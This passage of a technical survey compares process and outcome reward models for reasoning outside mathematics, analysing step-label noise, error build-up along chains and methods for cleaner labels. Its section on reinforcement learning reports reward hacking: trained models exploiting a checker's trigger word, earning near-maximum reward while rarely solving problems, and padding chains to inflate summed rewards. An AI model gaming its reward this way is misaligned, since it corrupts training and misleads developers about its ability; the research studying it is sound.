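If a process reward model (PRM) correctly gives a step a 99% chance of being correct, the mean squared difference between its prediction and the label is 0.010. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random raises this to 0.106, so about 90% of the PRM's squared error on such an easy step comes from label noise.

Label errors can also change the answer that weighted voting picks, even though the ranking of the chains stays the same. Suppose two chains with the same wrong answer score 0.35 each and one chain with the right answer scores 0.80. Weighted voting picks the right answer, by 0.80 to 0.70. With the error rates above, the scores become 0.51, 0.51 and 0.78, and the wrong answer wins by 1.02 to 0.78. Best-of-N would still pick the chain with the right answer, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

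### When the ranking reverses

Machine labellers make more mistakes on some kinds of step than on others. The next table uses invented error rates for two kinds. One is sound but hard to check, such as a step that relies on a real but obscure court ruling. The other is fluent but doubtful, such as an account of an untested mechanism.

| | Sound but hard to check | Fluent but doubtful |
|---|---|---|
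| Probability that the step is correct, $q$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate, $b$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Miss rate, $a$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score the PRM learns | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.635 |

The PRM now scores a step that is probably wrong higher than one that is almost certainly right. For each kind of step, $a+b$ is well below 1, which would preserve the ranking under uniform noise but doesn't here. More data doesn't help, because the PRM's scores approach 0.55 and 0.635 as the dataset grows.

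An ordinary audit that compares accuracy could miss this reversal, because the labeller mislabels 37% of the hard-to-check steps and 36.5% of the fluent ones. The difference is visible only if the auditor counts false alarms and misses separately for each kind of step. The reversal also requires the PRM to distinguish the two kinds, but obscure citations and smooth prose are easy to recognise from the text.

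Menon and colleagues identify conditions under which uneven noise leaves the ranking unchanged. Roughly, the labeller must err most often on steps whose correctness is uncertain and less often as the case becomes clearer, and the false-alarm rate must not rise relative to the miss rate as steps become more likely to be correct. A careful human annotator might come close to this pattern, but a judge model that fails to apply the Code's exception for merchants doesn't, because it mislabels a step that any commercial lawyer would find clear.

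They also prove that the best division of steps into "probably right" and "probably wrong" stays the same if a labeller is equally likely to flip a 1 or a 0 on any given step and flips it less than half the time. The order within each group can still change, and selecting the best chain depends on that order. For example, a step with $q=0.9$ scores 0.58 if the labeller flips 40% of its labels, which puts it below a step with $q=0.6$ and perfect labels.

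### False alarms along a chain

A chain usually passes only if all its steps pass. If a trained PRM wrongly rejects each sound step with probability 5%, independently of the others, a sound chain of $n$ steps passes with probability $0.95^n$. The table also shows a flawed chain of the same length, with one wrong step that the PRM misses 30% of the time.

| Steps | Sound chain passes | Flawed chain passes |
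|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 24% |
| 10 | 60% | 19% |
| 15 | 46% | 15% |
| 30 | 21% | 7% |

At every length, a sound chain is about three times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so the PRM remains useful for comparing chains of equal length. The harm comes when lengths differ, because a sound chain of 30 steps is less likely to pass than a flawed chain of five. In law or medicine, the longer answer may well be the one that checked for exceptions to a legal rule or for a patient's allergies.

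Clustered errors would do less damage. If the false alarms all fell in the same 5% of sound chains, the other 95% would pass regardless of length.

### Four kinds of reward model in fourteen fields

Lee and colleagues reused VersaPRM's training data to compare PRMs with ORMs. They argue that noisy step labels and long chains are reasons to prefer ORMs outside mathematics. They tested a discriminative and a generative version of each. A discriminative model reads a chain and outputs scores directly. A generative model writes a check of the chain before giving a verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", averaged over several checks. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the answer, while the generative PRM gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one and then judges the whole solution.

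To train the generative models, the researchers had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, write four checks for each training chain, and kept only those whose verdicts matched the existing labels. They then tested all four reward models on 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions in fourteen fields, with chains from five language models. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model chose one of 16 chains.

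| Chains written by | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative ORM did best in every row of the table, and the two discriminative models tied. Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which fits their results for small numbers of chains better than this table. When choosing among four chains, the generative PRM averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM. With 16 chains, these three models all averaged between 65.4% and 65.6%.

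In mathematics, the discriminative PRM trained on human labels beat the discriminative ORM, which did worse than even a majority vote with the smaller of two underlying models. The generative models did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

The researchers also tested the models trained on MMLU-Pro on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The generative ORM did best on the science questions. On the medical and legal questions, both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on chains from SmolLM3-3B and roughly matched it on chains from Gemma-2-9B. All the chains for these examinations came from these two models, because the other language models did worse than random guessing.

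Training on a single field hurt the discriminative models badly but the generative ones only a little. A developer with data only from law therefore has a reason, unrelated to step labels, to choose a generative model. However, the generative ORM took over a hundred times as long per chain as either discriminative model.

### The argument for outcome models

The case that Lee and colleagues make for outcome models can be set out as five premises:

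1. Outside mathematics, language models write the step labels, and many of the labels are wrong.
2. Wrong step labels make a PRM's scores less accurate.
3. A PRM combines many step scores, so its errors build up as chains get longer.
4. Harder questions in other fields produce longer chains, which have more chances to recover from a mistake, and a PRM trained under the first-error rule misses such recoveries.
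5. An ORM learns from the answer key and gives the whole chain one score, so it avoids these problems.

They conclude that developers should prefer an outcome reward model (ORM) when step labels are noisy or reasoning chains are long, and a generative ORM if their budget allows.

Zeng and colleagues' audit makes it very plausible that the dataset as a whole has noisy labels, but nobody measured the noise in each field. Without a figure for law, we can't check whether process reward models (PRMs) do worst where the labels are worst. VersaPRM's largest gain over majority voting was in law, which would be surprising if legal labels were especially bad and bad labels cancelled the benefit of a PRM.

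The evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying both the chance of flipping each label and the share of training examples affected. They then tested how well the trained PRMs could tell which solutions to grade-school problems reached the correct answer. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, the generative PRM much less so.

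The formula above predicts that equal flip rates below one half leave the ranking intact. One likely reason for the sensitivity despite this is the first-error rule, under which the PRM trains on each chain only up to its first 0. Suppose the real mistake is in step 8 and the flip rate is 10%. If the flips come before the developer cuts off the chain, there is a 52% chance that a false alarm in the first seven steps removes the mistake from the training data, and a further 5% chance that the mistake stays in with a label of 1. Only 43% of such mistakes reach the PRM with the correct label. Noise that is uniform across steps therefore removes late mistakes more often than early ones.

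It is also unclear how well random flips predict the harm from a judge model's errors. They could understate the harm, since systematic errors can reverse a ranking. They could also overstate it, because they add 0s to chains that reached the right answer and remove 0s from chains that didn't, which destroys information about the outcome as well as the steps. A judge that sees the reference answer mislabels some steps but preserves much of the information about the outcome.

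If wrong labels were the main handicap, correcting them should help. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to relabel the training data, though a parsing problem limited the replacements to about 60% of the step labels. With 16 chains per question, the discriminative PRM improved from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative PRM from 64.3% to 64.8%. With two or four chains, both did very slightly worse. The relabelled discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, which scored 65.4%, but only by about 25 questions.

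This weak response is little evidence that label noise explains the PRMs' results. It doesn't rule that explanation out, though, because nobody measured whether the new labels were more accurate.

**The loss of long chains.** The generative PRM was robust to random label flips, so the researchers point to the filter on written checks to explain its results outside mathematics. The filter kept a check for the generative ORM if its single verdict matched the outcome, but it kept a check for the generative PRM only if it matched the label of every step up to the first error. Long chains had more steps where the check could disagree with a label, so they were more likely to be filtered out.

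| Field | Kept for the generative ORM | Kept for the generative PRM | Length shift, ORM | Length shift, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| Biology | 42.0% | 30.4% | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| Economics | 50.9% | 37.0% | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Health | 40.5% | 27.7% | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 3.61 | 12.74 |
| All fields | 51.1% | 28.0% | 0.53 | 3.08 |

The length shift is the Wasserstein distance between the lengths of the training chains and those of the test chains. This is roughly the average number of steps to add to or remove from each chain in one set to match the other. The generative PRM's improvement over majority voting tended to be smaller in fields with a larger shift (correlation −0.63). Engineering, which has by far the largest shift, may also be difficult for other reasons.

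A direct test gave this explanation less support. Lee and colleagues relaxed the filter to keep any check of a wrong chain that reported an error anywhere. The length shift fell by about a third, from 3.08 to 2.00, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Either the remaining shift still caused most of the harm, or length wasn't the main problem.

**Chain length.** For the third premise, Lee and colleagues offer theorems about a chain's log-error, $\Delta$, which is the log of the model's score minus the log of the true probability that the answer is right. For a discriminative PRM and a chain of $T$ steps, they prove that

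$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the log-error per step. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and $\rho$ limits how far nearby errors can offset each other. The bracketed term must be positive. If it were 0.01, the root-mean-square log-error would be at least 0.22 for five steps and 0.39 for fifteen, corresponding to scores wrong by factors of about 1.25 and 1.47. The lower bound is higher for a generative PRM because its written checks vary from one sample to the next. For an ORM, the expected squared error stays below a constant at every length.

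The contrast depends heavily on the assumptions. The ORM's error stays bounded because the theorem assumes that its variance doesn't grow with length, yet longer chains could easily be harder for an ORM to judge too. The proof also multiplies the step scores, while the main experiments use the lowest one. The two methods did give results within half a point of each other, however. Finally, the proof assumes that a correct last step means every earlier step was correct, which is false for any chain that recovers from a mistake. The theorems don't include label noise, so they would apply equally to a PRM trained on perfect labels if its scores still varied enough from step to step.

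The measurements partly support the premise. Both PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs at recognising right answers as chains grew longer, from one or two steps in the shortest group to between 14 and 162 in the longest. The researchers also correlated the average chain length in each field with each model's improvement over majority voting. The correlations were −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only fourteen fields, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the generative PRM's is.

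On ProcessBench solutions that contained a wrong step but ended correctly, both PRMs did much worse than the ORMs. A larger underlying model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs followed the first-error rule more faithfully. The researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other chains to test whether the ORMs had merely memorised answers. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so they were evidently using the reasoning.

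This test counts a low score as a mistake when a solution contains a wrong step but reaches the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues, using the same benchmark, counted finding the wrong step as a success. A PRM that finds the wrong steps in these solutions therefore does well by their standard and badly on this test. The comparison is fair for a developer who wants right answers, but misleading for one who wants to know whether the argument holds. It also covers only mathematics. Lee and colleagues didn't count recoveries in MMLU-Pro because the count would have depended on the accuracy of the machine-written labels.

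**Outcome labels.** The last premise treats the answer key as cleaner than the step labels. The key isn't very clean in some subjects, as the flawed questions in virology and professional law show. An ORM also learns to reward chains that reach the right option through bad reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* gives some reassurance about this second problem. It trains a PRM from final answers alone, by learning which steps best explain why a chain failed. When the researchers replaced 20% of the correct training chains with ones that contained an error but reached the right answer, the PRM's average F1 score for locating errors on ProcessBench fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. On multiple-choice law questions, however, such chains could make up more than 20% of those that reach the right answer.

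The generative ORM's lead, the strongest result in the comparison, also reflects more than the choice of labels. That model was trained on about 172,000 written checks and the generative PRM on about 94,000, and each check carried some of QwQ-32B's knowledge of the subject. The discriminative models give a fairer comparison of outcome and step labels, and outside mathematics they tied. That is a good reason to use outcome labels, which cost less, when the only aim is to choose answers. But an ORM can't show a lawyer or doctor which step to distrust, and that may be the main reason for wanting a PRM.

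### How wrong labels can still improve answers

A PRM learns from many similar steps, so scattered mistakes partly cancel. If a labeller flips 20% of labels at random, 80% of the labels for a group of sound steps are still 1s, compared with 20% for a group of wrong steps, and the PRM can easily separate the two groups. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) repeats the estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If that estimate is right, Lightman and colleagues' PRM did well despite a great deal of noise.

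Scoring errors on a step that all the candidate chains share can also cancel out. If all sixteen chains on a question open by citing the same obscure ruling and the reward model wrongly marks that step as incorrect, every chain's score drops by a similar amount and the top-scoring chain may not change. But if only the better chains cite the ruling, the error can give a worse chain the highest score.

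Labels can also help by indicating whether the final answer is correct. For example, a labeller with the reference answer but no legal knowledge could label every step 1 except the last step of a chain that ends wrongly, which it would label 0. It would never find a mistake in the middle of an argument. But a PRM trained on these labels could still learn to give the last step a low score when the answer is wrong. Ranking chains by their lowest step score would then work much like ranking them with an ORM.

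A real judge does better than this imaginary one, but its labels allow the same shortcut. VersaPRM's judge had to label at least one step 0 in every chain with a wrong answer, so the PRM could choose better answers by learning to recognize such chains. The discriminative PRM and ORM tied outside mathematics, as one would expect if the PRM had mainly learned to do this, but useful step information offset by noise could produce the same tie.

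### Final-answer accuracy as evidence of label quality

Developers usually judge step labels by whether the resulting PRM chooses more right answers. A gain over majority voting, such as VersaPRM's in law, is evidence that the labels carried some information about which chains end correctly. Showing that the step labels added something requires comparing the PRM with an ORM built on the same model and trained on the same chains. Lee and colleagues' discriminative PRM outperformed such an ORM in mathematics, where it was trained on human labels, but not outside mathematics, where the labels were machine-written.

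Even if a PRM beats an ORM, that wouldn't show that the labels mark the right steps. Suppose every candidate chain on the bicycle question ends with the answer that there is a contract, some through the Code's exception and others through the false rule that all promises to keep an offer open are binding. Any choice gets full marks, so the test can't detect a PRM that prefers the false rule. It also can't detect a preference for a false biological mechanism that predicts the right result. Label errors of this kind can be common and systematic without affecting the accuracy of the answers.

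Better labels can even reduce final-answer accuracy. A PRM with perfect step labels should give a low score to a chain that reaches the correct answer, "yes, there is a contract," through faulty legal reasoning. If the only other chain has one mistake and the wrong answer, it should also score low, and the PRM may rank it first. An ORM would tend to score the right answer higher because it is trained on final answers. Physician review of medical labels most clearly improved the share of wrong steps caught, which a test of final answers would not measure.

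A poor result is equally hard to interpret. The labels may be good but the rule for combining step scores may be unsuitable, as Zhang and colleagues found when they multiplied the scores of PRMs trained on rollout labels. The candidate chains also limit the score. The 16 chains from Llama-3.1-8B included a correct one on 85.9% of questions, so no reward model could have scored higher. On questions where all the chains agree, every reward model gets the same result.

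Small test sets add to the difficulty. A one-point difference in accuracy is about 21 questions across all fourteen fields, but only one or two of the 145 in law. Comparing two sets of legal step labels by final-answer accuracy would probably show no clear difference, even if one set had far fewer errors.

### Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward

A language model trained on a PRM's scores can learn to produce steps that the PRM overrates. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly rewards for final answers in mathematics and code. They conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a language model can learn to trigger can stall its progress or make its accuracy collapse.

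The theory for random errors closely resembles the formula for noisy step labels. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $b$ the chance that a right answer doesn't. Accuracy should improve when $1-a-b$ is positive, stay the same when it is zero and decline when it is negative. Experiments on Python programming tasks with artificial reward errors matched this prediction.

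In the theory, noise affects the speed of learning but not the final result. Real training runs end before reaching that result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in these experiments was 20.8 with clean rewards. At $1-a-b=0.3$, it was 16.0 when most of the errors rejected right answers and 14.6 when most of them accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers was therefore somewhat more harmful than rejecting right ones at the same overall level of noise.

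Label errors triggered by a specific feature of an answer can be far more harmful than random errors. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

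A trained PRM behaves more like the checker with the trigger than like the random noise in Rad and colleagues' analysis. It gives the same text the same score every time, so its mistakes depend on the wording, even if they began as random label errors. In the invented example above, a language model could get a higher reward by replacing sound steps that are hard to check (0.55) with fluent, doubtful ones (0.635). The model can already write fluently, so it would find this exploit easily.

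Experiments in mathematics confirm this danger. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on PRM rewards could earn nearly the maximum reward while solving fewer than 4% of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a PRM scored whole solutions.

Some of these failures would occur even with perfect labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models added steps when the reward included an average of the step scores, and shrank their solutions to a single step under a different formula. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research that identified summing step rewards as a primary cause of the problem and substantially reduced it by using the lowest future reward instead. When rewards are summed, a chain of legal reasoning could earn a high total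 by restating the facts ten times, since every restatement is true. Label definitions like VersaPRM's, which give redundant but accurate steps a 1, make this padding more likely.

There is less evidence from other fields. The most informative case in Gupta and Joshi's review involved a medical judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of unmet criteria, as measured against a panel of stronger models. But during training, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%, and an audit before training would have given little warning of this. The share didn't grow with a strong judge, but judges working without the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The list apparently left out much of what made an answer good, and more accurate labels wouldn't fix that.

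*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared four sources of step rewards for medical questions with images. GPT-5-mini gave the best average results with both underlying models and both training methods. It beat Med-PRM, but Med-PRM couldn't see the images, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of Med-PRM's training labels. In finance, Fin-PRM's advantage over rewarding only the final answer suggests that imperfect step labels don't always lead to failure. None of these experiments varied the accuracy of step labels while keeping everything else the same, and none involved law, biology or economics beyond finance.

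Training with outcome rewards can also provide step-level credit without a separate PRM. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a particular kind of step reward. When several sampled answers share an opening, their average reward acts as a score for that opening, much like a rollout label. A separate PRM therefore has to improve on the credit GRPO already provides. It has room to do so in law and biology, because GRPO's credit, like all rollout labels, scores a false rule that leads to the right answer as highly as a true one.

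## Ways to train on fewer wrong labels

Relabelling VersaPRM's training data with another model made little difference to the resulting PRMs, and experts can't read half a million steps. Other methods try to make better use of the labels a developer already has, or take labels from sources where mistakes are rarer. Each method depends on an assumption about where the errors are, and most of the evidence for those assumptions comes from mathematics.

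### Trusting labels that several sources share

*DC-W2S* assumes that a label is more likely to be wrong when its sources disagree, and tests this idea in biology. Its questions come from PerturbQA, a benchmark built from experiments that suppress one gene in human cells and measure the activity of others. One task is to predict whether suppressing gene A changes gene B's activity, and the other is to predict whether that activity rises or falls. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generated 351,000 reasoning chains with about 4.2 million steps in total.

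Each step's label was the majority of six votes. Three votes came from one judge, Qwen3-32B, under three prompts that all included the reference answer. One prompt added nothing else, one added facts about the genes, and one added those facts and a few examples. The other three votes came from rollouts by three smaller Qwen3 models, with eight continuations per step and a threshold of one half. Six votes can tie, and the paper gives no rule for ties.

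The agreement score for a step is 1 minus the variance of its votes. If a share $p$ of the sources vote "correct", the score is

$$1 - p(1-p)$$

so a 5–1 vote scores $1 - \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.86$ and a 3–3 vote scores 0.75, the minimum. A 4–2 vote scores 0.78, hardly more than a tie. The direction of the vote doesn't matter, so five votes for "incorrect" also give 0.86.

A second score averages the agreement scores of the 20 most similar steps elsewhere in the data (the step's neighbours). A text-embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, finds these neighbours, and some versions also require the genes to be biologically related. The score shows whether the sources agreed about each neighbour, not whether the neighbours got the same label. If the sources unanimously labelled ten neighbours correct and the other ten incorrect, the score would still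 be 1.

The two scores divide the steps into four groups. The researchers trained PRMs on each group alone, and on the first group combined with each of the others. The table gives F1 scores for the answers those PRMs selected in a type of cell that was not in the training data.

| Sources agree on the step | Sources agree on its neighbours | Group alone | Combined with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
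| Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

When a PRM is trained on each group alone, the groups rank as the method predicts. But when the training data already includes the first group, adding the least reliable group helps about as much as adding either of the others.

*DC-W2S* uses the groups in two ways. Masking leaves the labels from chosen groups out of the training loss. Sampling picks whole chains, one at a time, so that each group supplies as close to a quarter of the steps as possible. The sampling rule is therefore designed for variety rather than for a higher share of reliable labels.

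### What selecting chains gained

The researchers trained on three types of cell, tested on those and a fourth, and had the PRM choose the best of eight chains. The figures below are F1 scores, except in the last row, which shows accuracies.

| Test | Comparison | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Four cell types | Six sources against one | 68.5 against 66.9 |
| Held-out cell type | 100,000 selected chains against all 351,000 | about 64.5 against 64.0 |
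| Four cell types, chains from another model | 100,000 selected chains against all | 72.3 to 72.4 against 73.7 |
| Questions linking genetic variants to disease | 100,000 selected chains against all | 84.1% to 84.5% against 83.5% |

The PRM was clearly useful. On the four cell types, a plain majority vote scored 57.8 and VersaPRM 57.2. The gains from selecting chains are much smaller, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Gadetsky and colleagues repeated best-of-8 tests in mathematics with three random seeds and found spreads of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the PRM and the test, which gives a rough idea of normal variation. A half-point gain could easily be chance. The 1.6-point gain from using six sources is more credible because it appeared in all four cell types, though it also falls within that range.

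The percentages in the transfer test are consistent with 290 questions, so selection gained two or three more correct answers. When the researchers used protein sequences to decide which genes were related, a PRM trained only on the least reliable of the four groups reached 85.2%, unexpectedly beating one trained only on the most reliable group, which reached 79.0%. With gene profiles based on cell images, the most reliable group did better (82.4% against 80.3%). The results suggest that a developer can save computing time by dropping more than two-thirds of the chains with little loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the dropped chains had worse labels.

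The paper defines success as choosing the right final answer, so none of its results measure the accuracy of the step labels. All six sources also depended on the reference answer, so a false mechanism that predicts the right result, like the one in the liver-cancer example, could receive all six votes and be placed in the most trusted group. The rollouts are especially weak evidence because each question has only two possible answers.

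The sources probably share many other errors, because all six votes came from Qwen3 models, and Qwen3-4B also wrote the chains, ran some of the rollouts and was the starting point for the PRM. Replacing the large judge with Qwen3-4B barely changed the result (68.6 against 68.5). The researchers take this as a sign that voting makes up for weak labellers. The result would also barely change if the PRM had mainly learned to recognise right answers, which every source could reveal.

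*DC-W2S* also proves a limit on how often the trained PRM misjudges steps. The proof assigns each step $z$ a reliability $p(z)$ and assumes that it is calibrated:

$$\Pr(\text{the label of } z \text{ is correct}) = p(z)$$

Among steps with a reliability of 0.9, nine in ten labels must therefore be correct. If all six sources misread a rule in the same way, they agree perfectly on wrong labels, so a reliability based on agreement would be far too high. According to the paper, the limit weakens as calibration gets worse, but measuring calibration would take expert labels. The proof also assumes that similar steps have the same correct label, but "the drug lowers G through T" and "the drug raises G through T" are nearly identical as text, and at most one is true.

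### Correcting for the labelling model's ability

*SCAN* assumes that errors in rollout labels follow from the completer's ability and, unlike the noise-aware method, corrects them without a judge. It measures ability on each question as the share of the completer's attempts from scratch that reach the reference answer. On 3,400 human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench, rollouts tended to place the first error too early on questions the completer seldom solved. Rollouts from the stronger completers tended to place it too late on questions those completers usually solved, because they could repair the mistake.

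The method keeps only questions on which the completer does well. Chains with the right answer count as correct throughout, without any rollouts. For chains with the wrong answer, the first step with no successful continuation counts as the first error. The two steps before it get a soft label, which divides the success rate $c$ after the step by the completer's ability $s$:

$$\text{label} = \min\left(\frac{c}{s},\, 1\right)$$

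Earlier steps get a label of 1. If a strong completer solves a question 80% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. A weaker completer with rates of 40% and 20% gives the same label. Using only the success rate after the step would have given 0.40 for the strong completer and 0.20 for the weaker one.

The share of wrongly labelled solutions, measured against ProcessBench's human labels, fell from 56% to 19% with one completer and from 52% to 29% with another. Part of that drop probably comes from discarding hard questions. A PRM trained on 197,000 chains labelled this way scored 59.1 for locating errors, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The correction also helped when rollouts were combined with a judge model, raising the score from 52.5 to 60.8 with 100,000 chains in each case.

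The only test outside mathematics used the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The PRM chose a correct answer from eight candidates 39.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a majority vote, a gain of about four questions. All its training labels came from mathematics, so the result doesn't show whether the labelling method works in other fields.

For the method to work in law or biology, the completer would, among other things, have to fail every time it continues from a wrong step, because the method uses that total failure to find the first error. On yes/no questions, the completer would usually guess the right answer at least once, even after a wrong step.

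The ability score would also have to measure knowledge and not luck. A completer that knows nothing about a yes/no question is right half the time from scratch and half the time after a worthless step, so the label is 0.5/0.5 = 1. One untested remedy is to subtract the guessing rate $g$ from both numbers:

$$\frac{c-g}{s-g}$$

With $s = 0.8$, $c = 0.65$ and $g = 0.5$, the label falls from 0.81 to 0.5. But with eight continuations per step, the standard error of that 0.5 is about 0.56, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 250.

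Chains that reach the right answer get no further check, so their reasoning would have to be sound. *SCAN* lists this among its limitations. The answer key would also have to be accurate. Adding some machine-generated mathematics questions made the PRM noticeably worse, and the researchers suspect that many of those questions had wrong answers or no solution.

Even if all this held, dropping the questions that the completer seldom solves would remove many that depend on little-known exceptions, which are the ones a specialist PRM most needs. In a sample of 60 errors, the trained PRM also caught fewer errors in concepts (10 of 20) and logic (9 of 20) than in calculation (15 of 20). Most errors in biology are closer to conceptual or logical ones.

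### Exact labels from logic

Some researchers avoid label errors by training on problems where a program can check every step. They assume that this training will also make a PRM better at judging other kinds of reasoning. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they called FoVer to label 40,000 steps, half of which contain errors. Half the steps come from logic problems and were checked by the solver Z3. The others come from formal proofs about grade-school word problems and were checked by Isabelle.

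To check a step, Z3 looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the premises are "if a merchant signs the promise, it is binding" and "a merchant signed the promise". The step "the promise is binding" follows, because no such case exists. If the second premise were "the promise is binding", the step "a merchant signed it" would fail, because a promise could be binding for another reason. The label is exact, but it only covers whether the step follows from the premises. If the false rule from step 3 of the bicycle chain were a premise, Z3 would accept any conclusion that follows from it.

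Kamoi and colleagues trained two language models on these labels and compared each with the same model before training. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model chose one of seven chains.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8, 54.8 | 58.0, 60.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (two tests) | 47.8, 55.6 | 58.4, 58.4 |
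| Short puzzles about schedules, swapped objects and word order | 74.0, 80.0 | 69.7, 70.7 |

The exam questions are closest to law, biology and economics, and the results on them are inconclusive. The researchers used 250 questions from the larger tests, so one model answered about five fewer correctly and the other about six more. Neither change is statistically significant, and there are no results for individual fields. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels for mathematics did slightly better on the same questions, at 62.0%. The clearest gains, all with Llama-3.1-8B, came on tasks that resemble logic problems.

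*VeriBound* (2026) offers a theory of why such training transfers. Its upper limit on a PRM's error in a new task depends partly on how much that task differs from the training tasks, so the guarantee is probably weak for legal reasoning. The paper also lists MMLU among the tests where FoVer improves results, but in the results above, FoVer didn't improve the Llama model's performance on MMLU.

Training on formal logic may also make a PRM too strict. In one example, the untrained model scored a step that rounded 5.444 to 5.44 at 1.00, while the trained PRM scored it at only 0.68. Lawyers and doctors leave many obvious premises unstated, so a PRM this strict could mark many correct steps in their fields as wrong.

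### Exact labels from planning problems

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses planning problems, such as stacking blocks, running a lift or delivering parcels, in which a sequence of actions has to turn a starting situation into a goal. Each action is a step, and planning software grades it exactly.

| Reward | Meaning | Example from parcel delivery |
|---|---|---|
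| 0 | The action is impossible | Loading a parcel that is in another city |
| 0.25 | The goal is now out of reach | Rare in these problems |
| 0.5 | The best plan from here has to return to an earlier situation | Driving away from a parcel that still has to be loaded |
| 0.75 | The action is allowed but isn't part of any shortest plan | Taking a detour |
| 1 | The action is part of a shortest plan | Loading the parcel and setting off |

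The dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems. Its labels combine validity with progress, so a permitted but wasteful step scores below 1. The steps follow fixed templates and don't read like a language model's reasoning, so the researchers mixed them with existing mathematics data. They then tested how well the PRMs found the first error in reasoning chains from several fields. The table gives the F1 scores for biology and medicine, without and with the planning data.

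| PRM | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on PRM800K | 25.0, 36.6 | 24.0, 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 21.9, 27.1 | 23.9, 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing PRM | 22.8, 29.6 | 23.5, 26.7 |

These are the most direct results for exact labels outside mathematics, since they measure how well PRMs find errors rather than choose answers. The gains are consistent, but even the best scores are low, and the test doesn't cover law or economics. More data could also explain the improvement. For the first two PRMs, the planning steps roughly doubled the training set, and the researchers didn't test the effect of adding the same amount of mathematics data. Changing the training objective also helped. Using squared error and keeping PRM800K's neutral label as a separate level raised the biology score from 17.7 to 21.9, nearly as much as adding the planning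 data then did.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and found that planning data made PRMs better at noticing invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. They suggest that the PRMs learned to check whether an action's preconditions hold. If so, planning data might also help PRMs catch missing prerequisites, the type of error that the PRM trained on MedPRMBench missed most often. Pisano and Navigli's tests don't measure missing prerequisites separately.

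Developers could write similar checkers for some parts of biology and economics. A short program that lists the possible children in the haemophilia question could label "all her sons will inherit the variant" as wrong, and do the same for thousands of invented families. An equation solver could check that employment rises from 50 to 70 in the minimum-wage example, but not whether the town has only one large employer. The labels would be correct if the assumptions held, but experts would still have to judge those.

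### Training without step labels or answers

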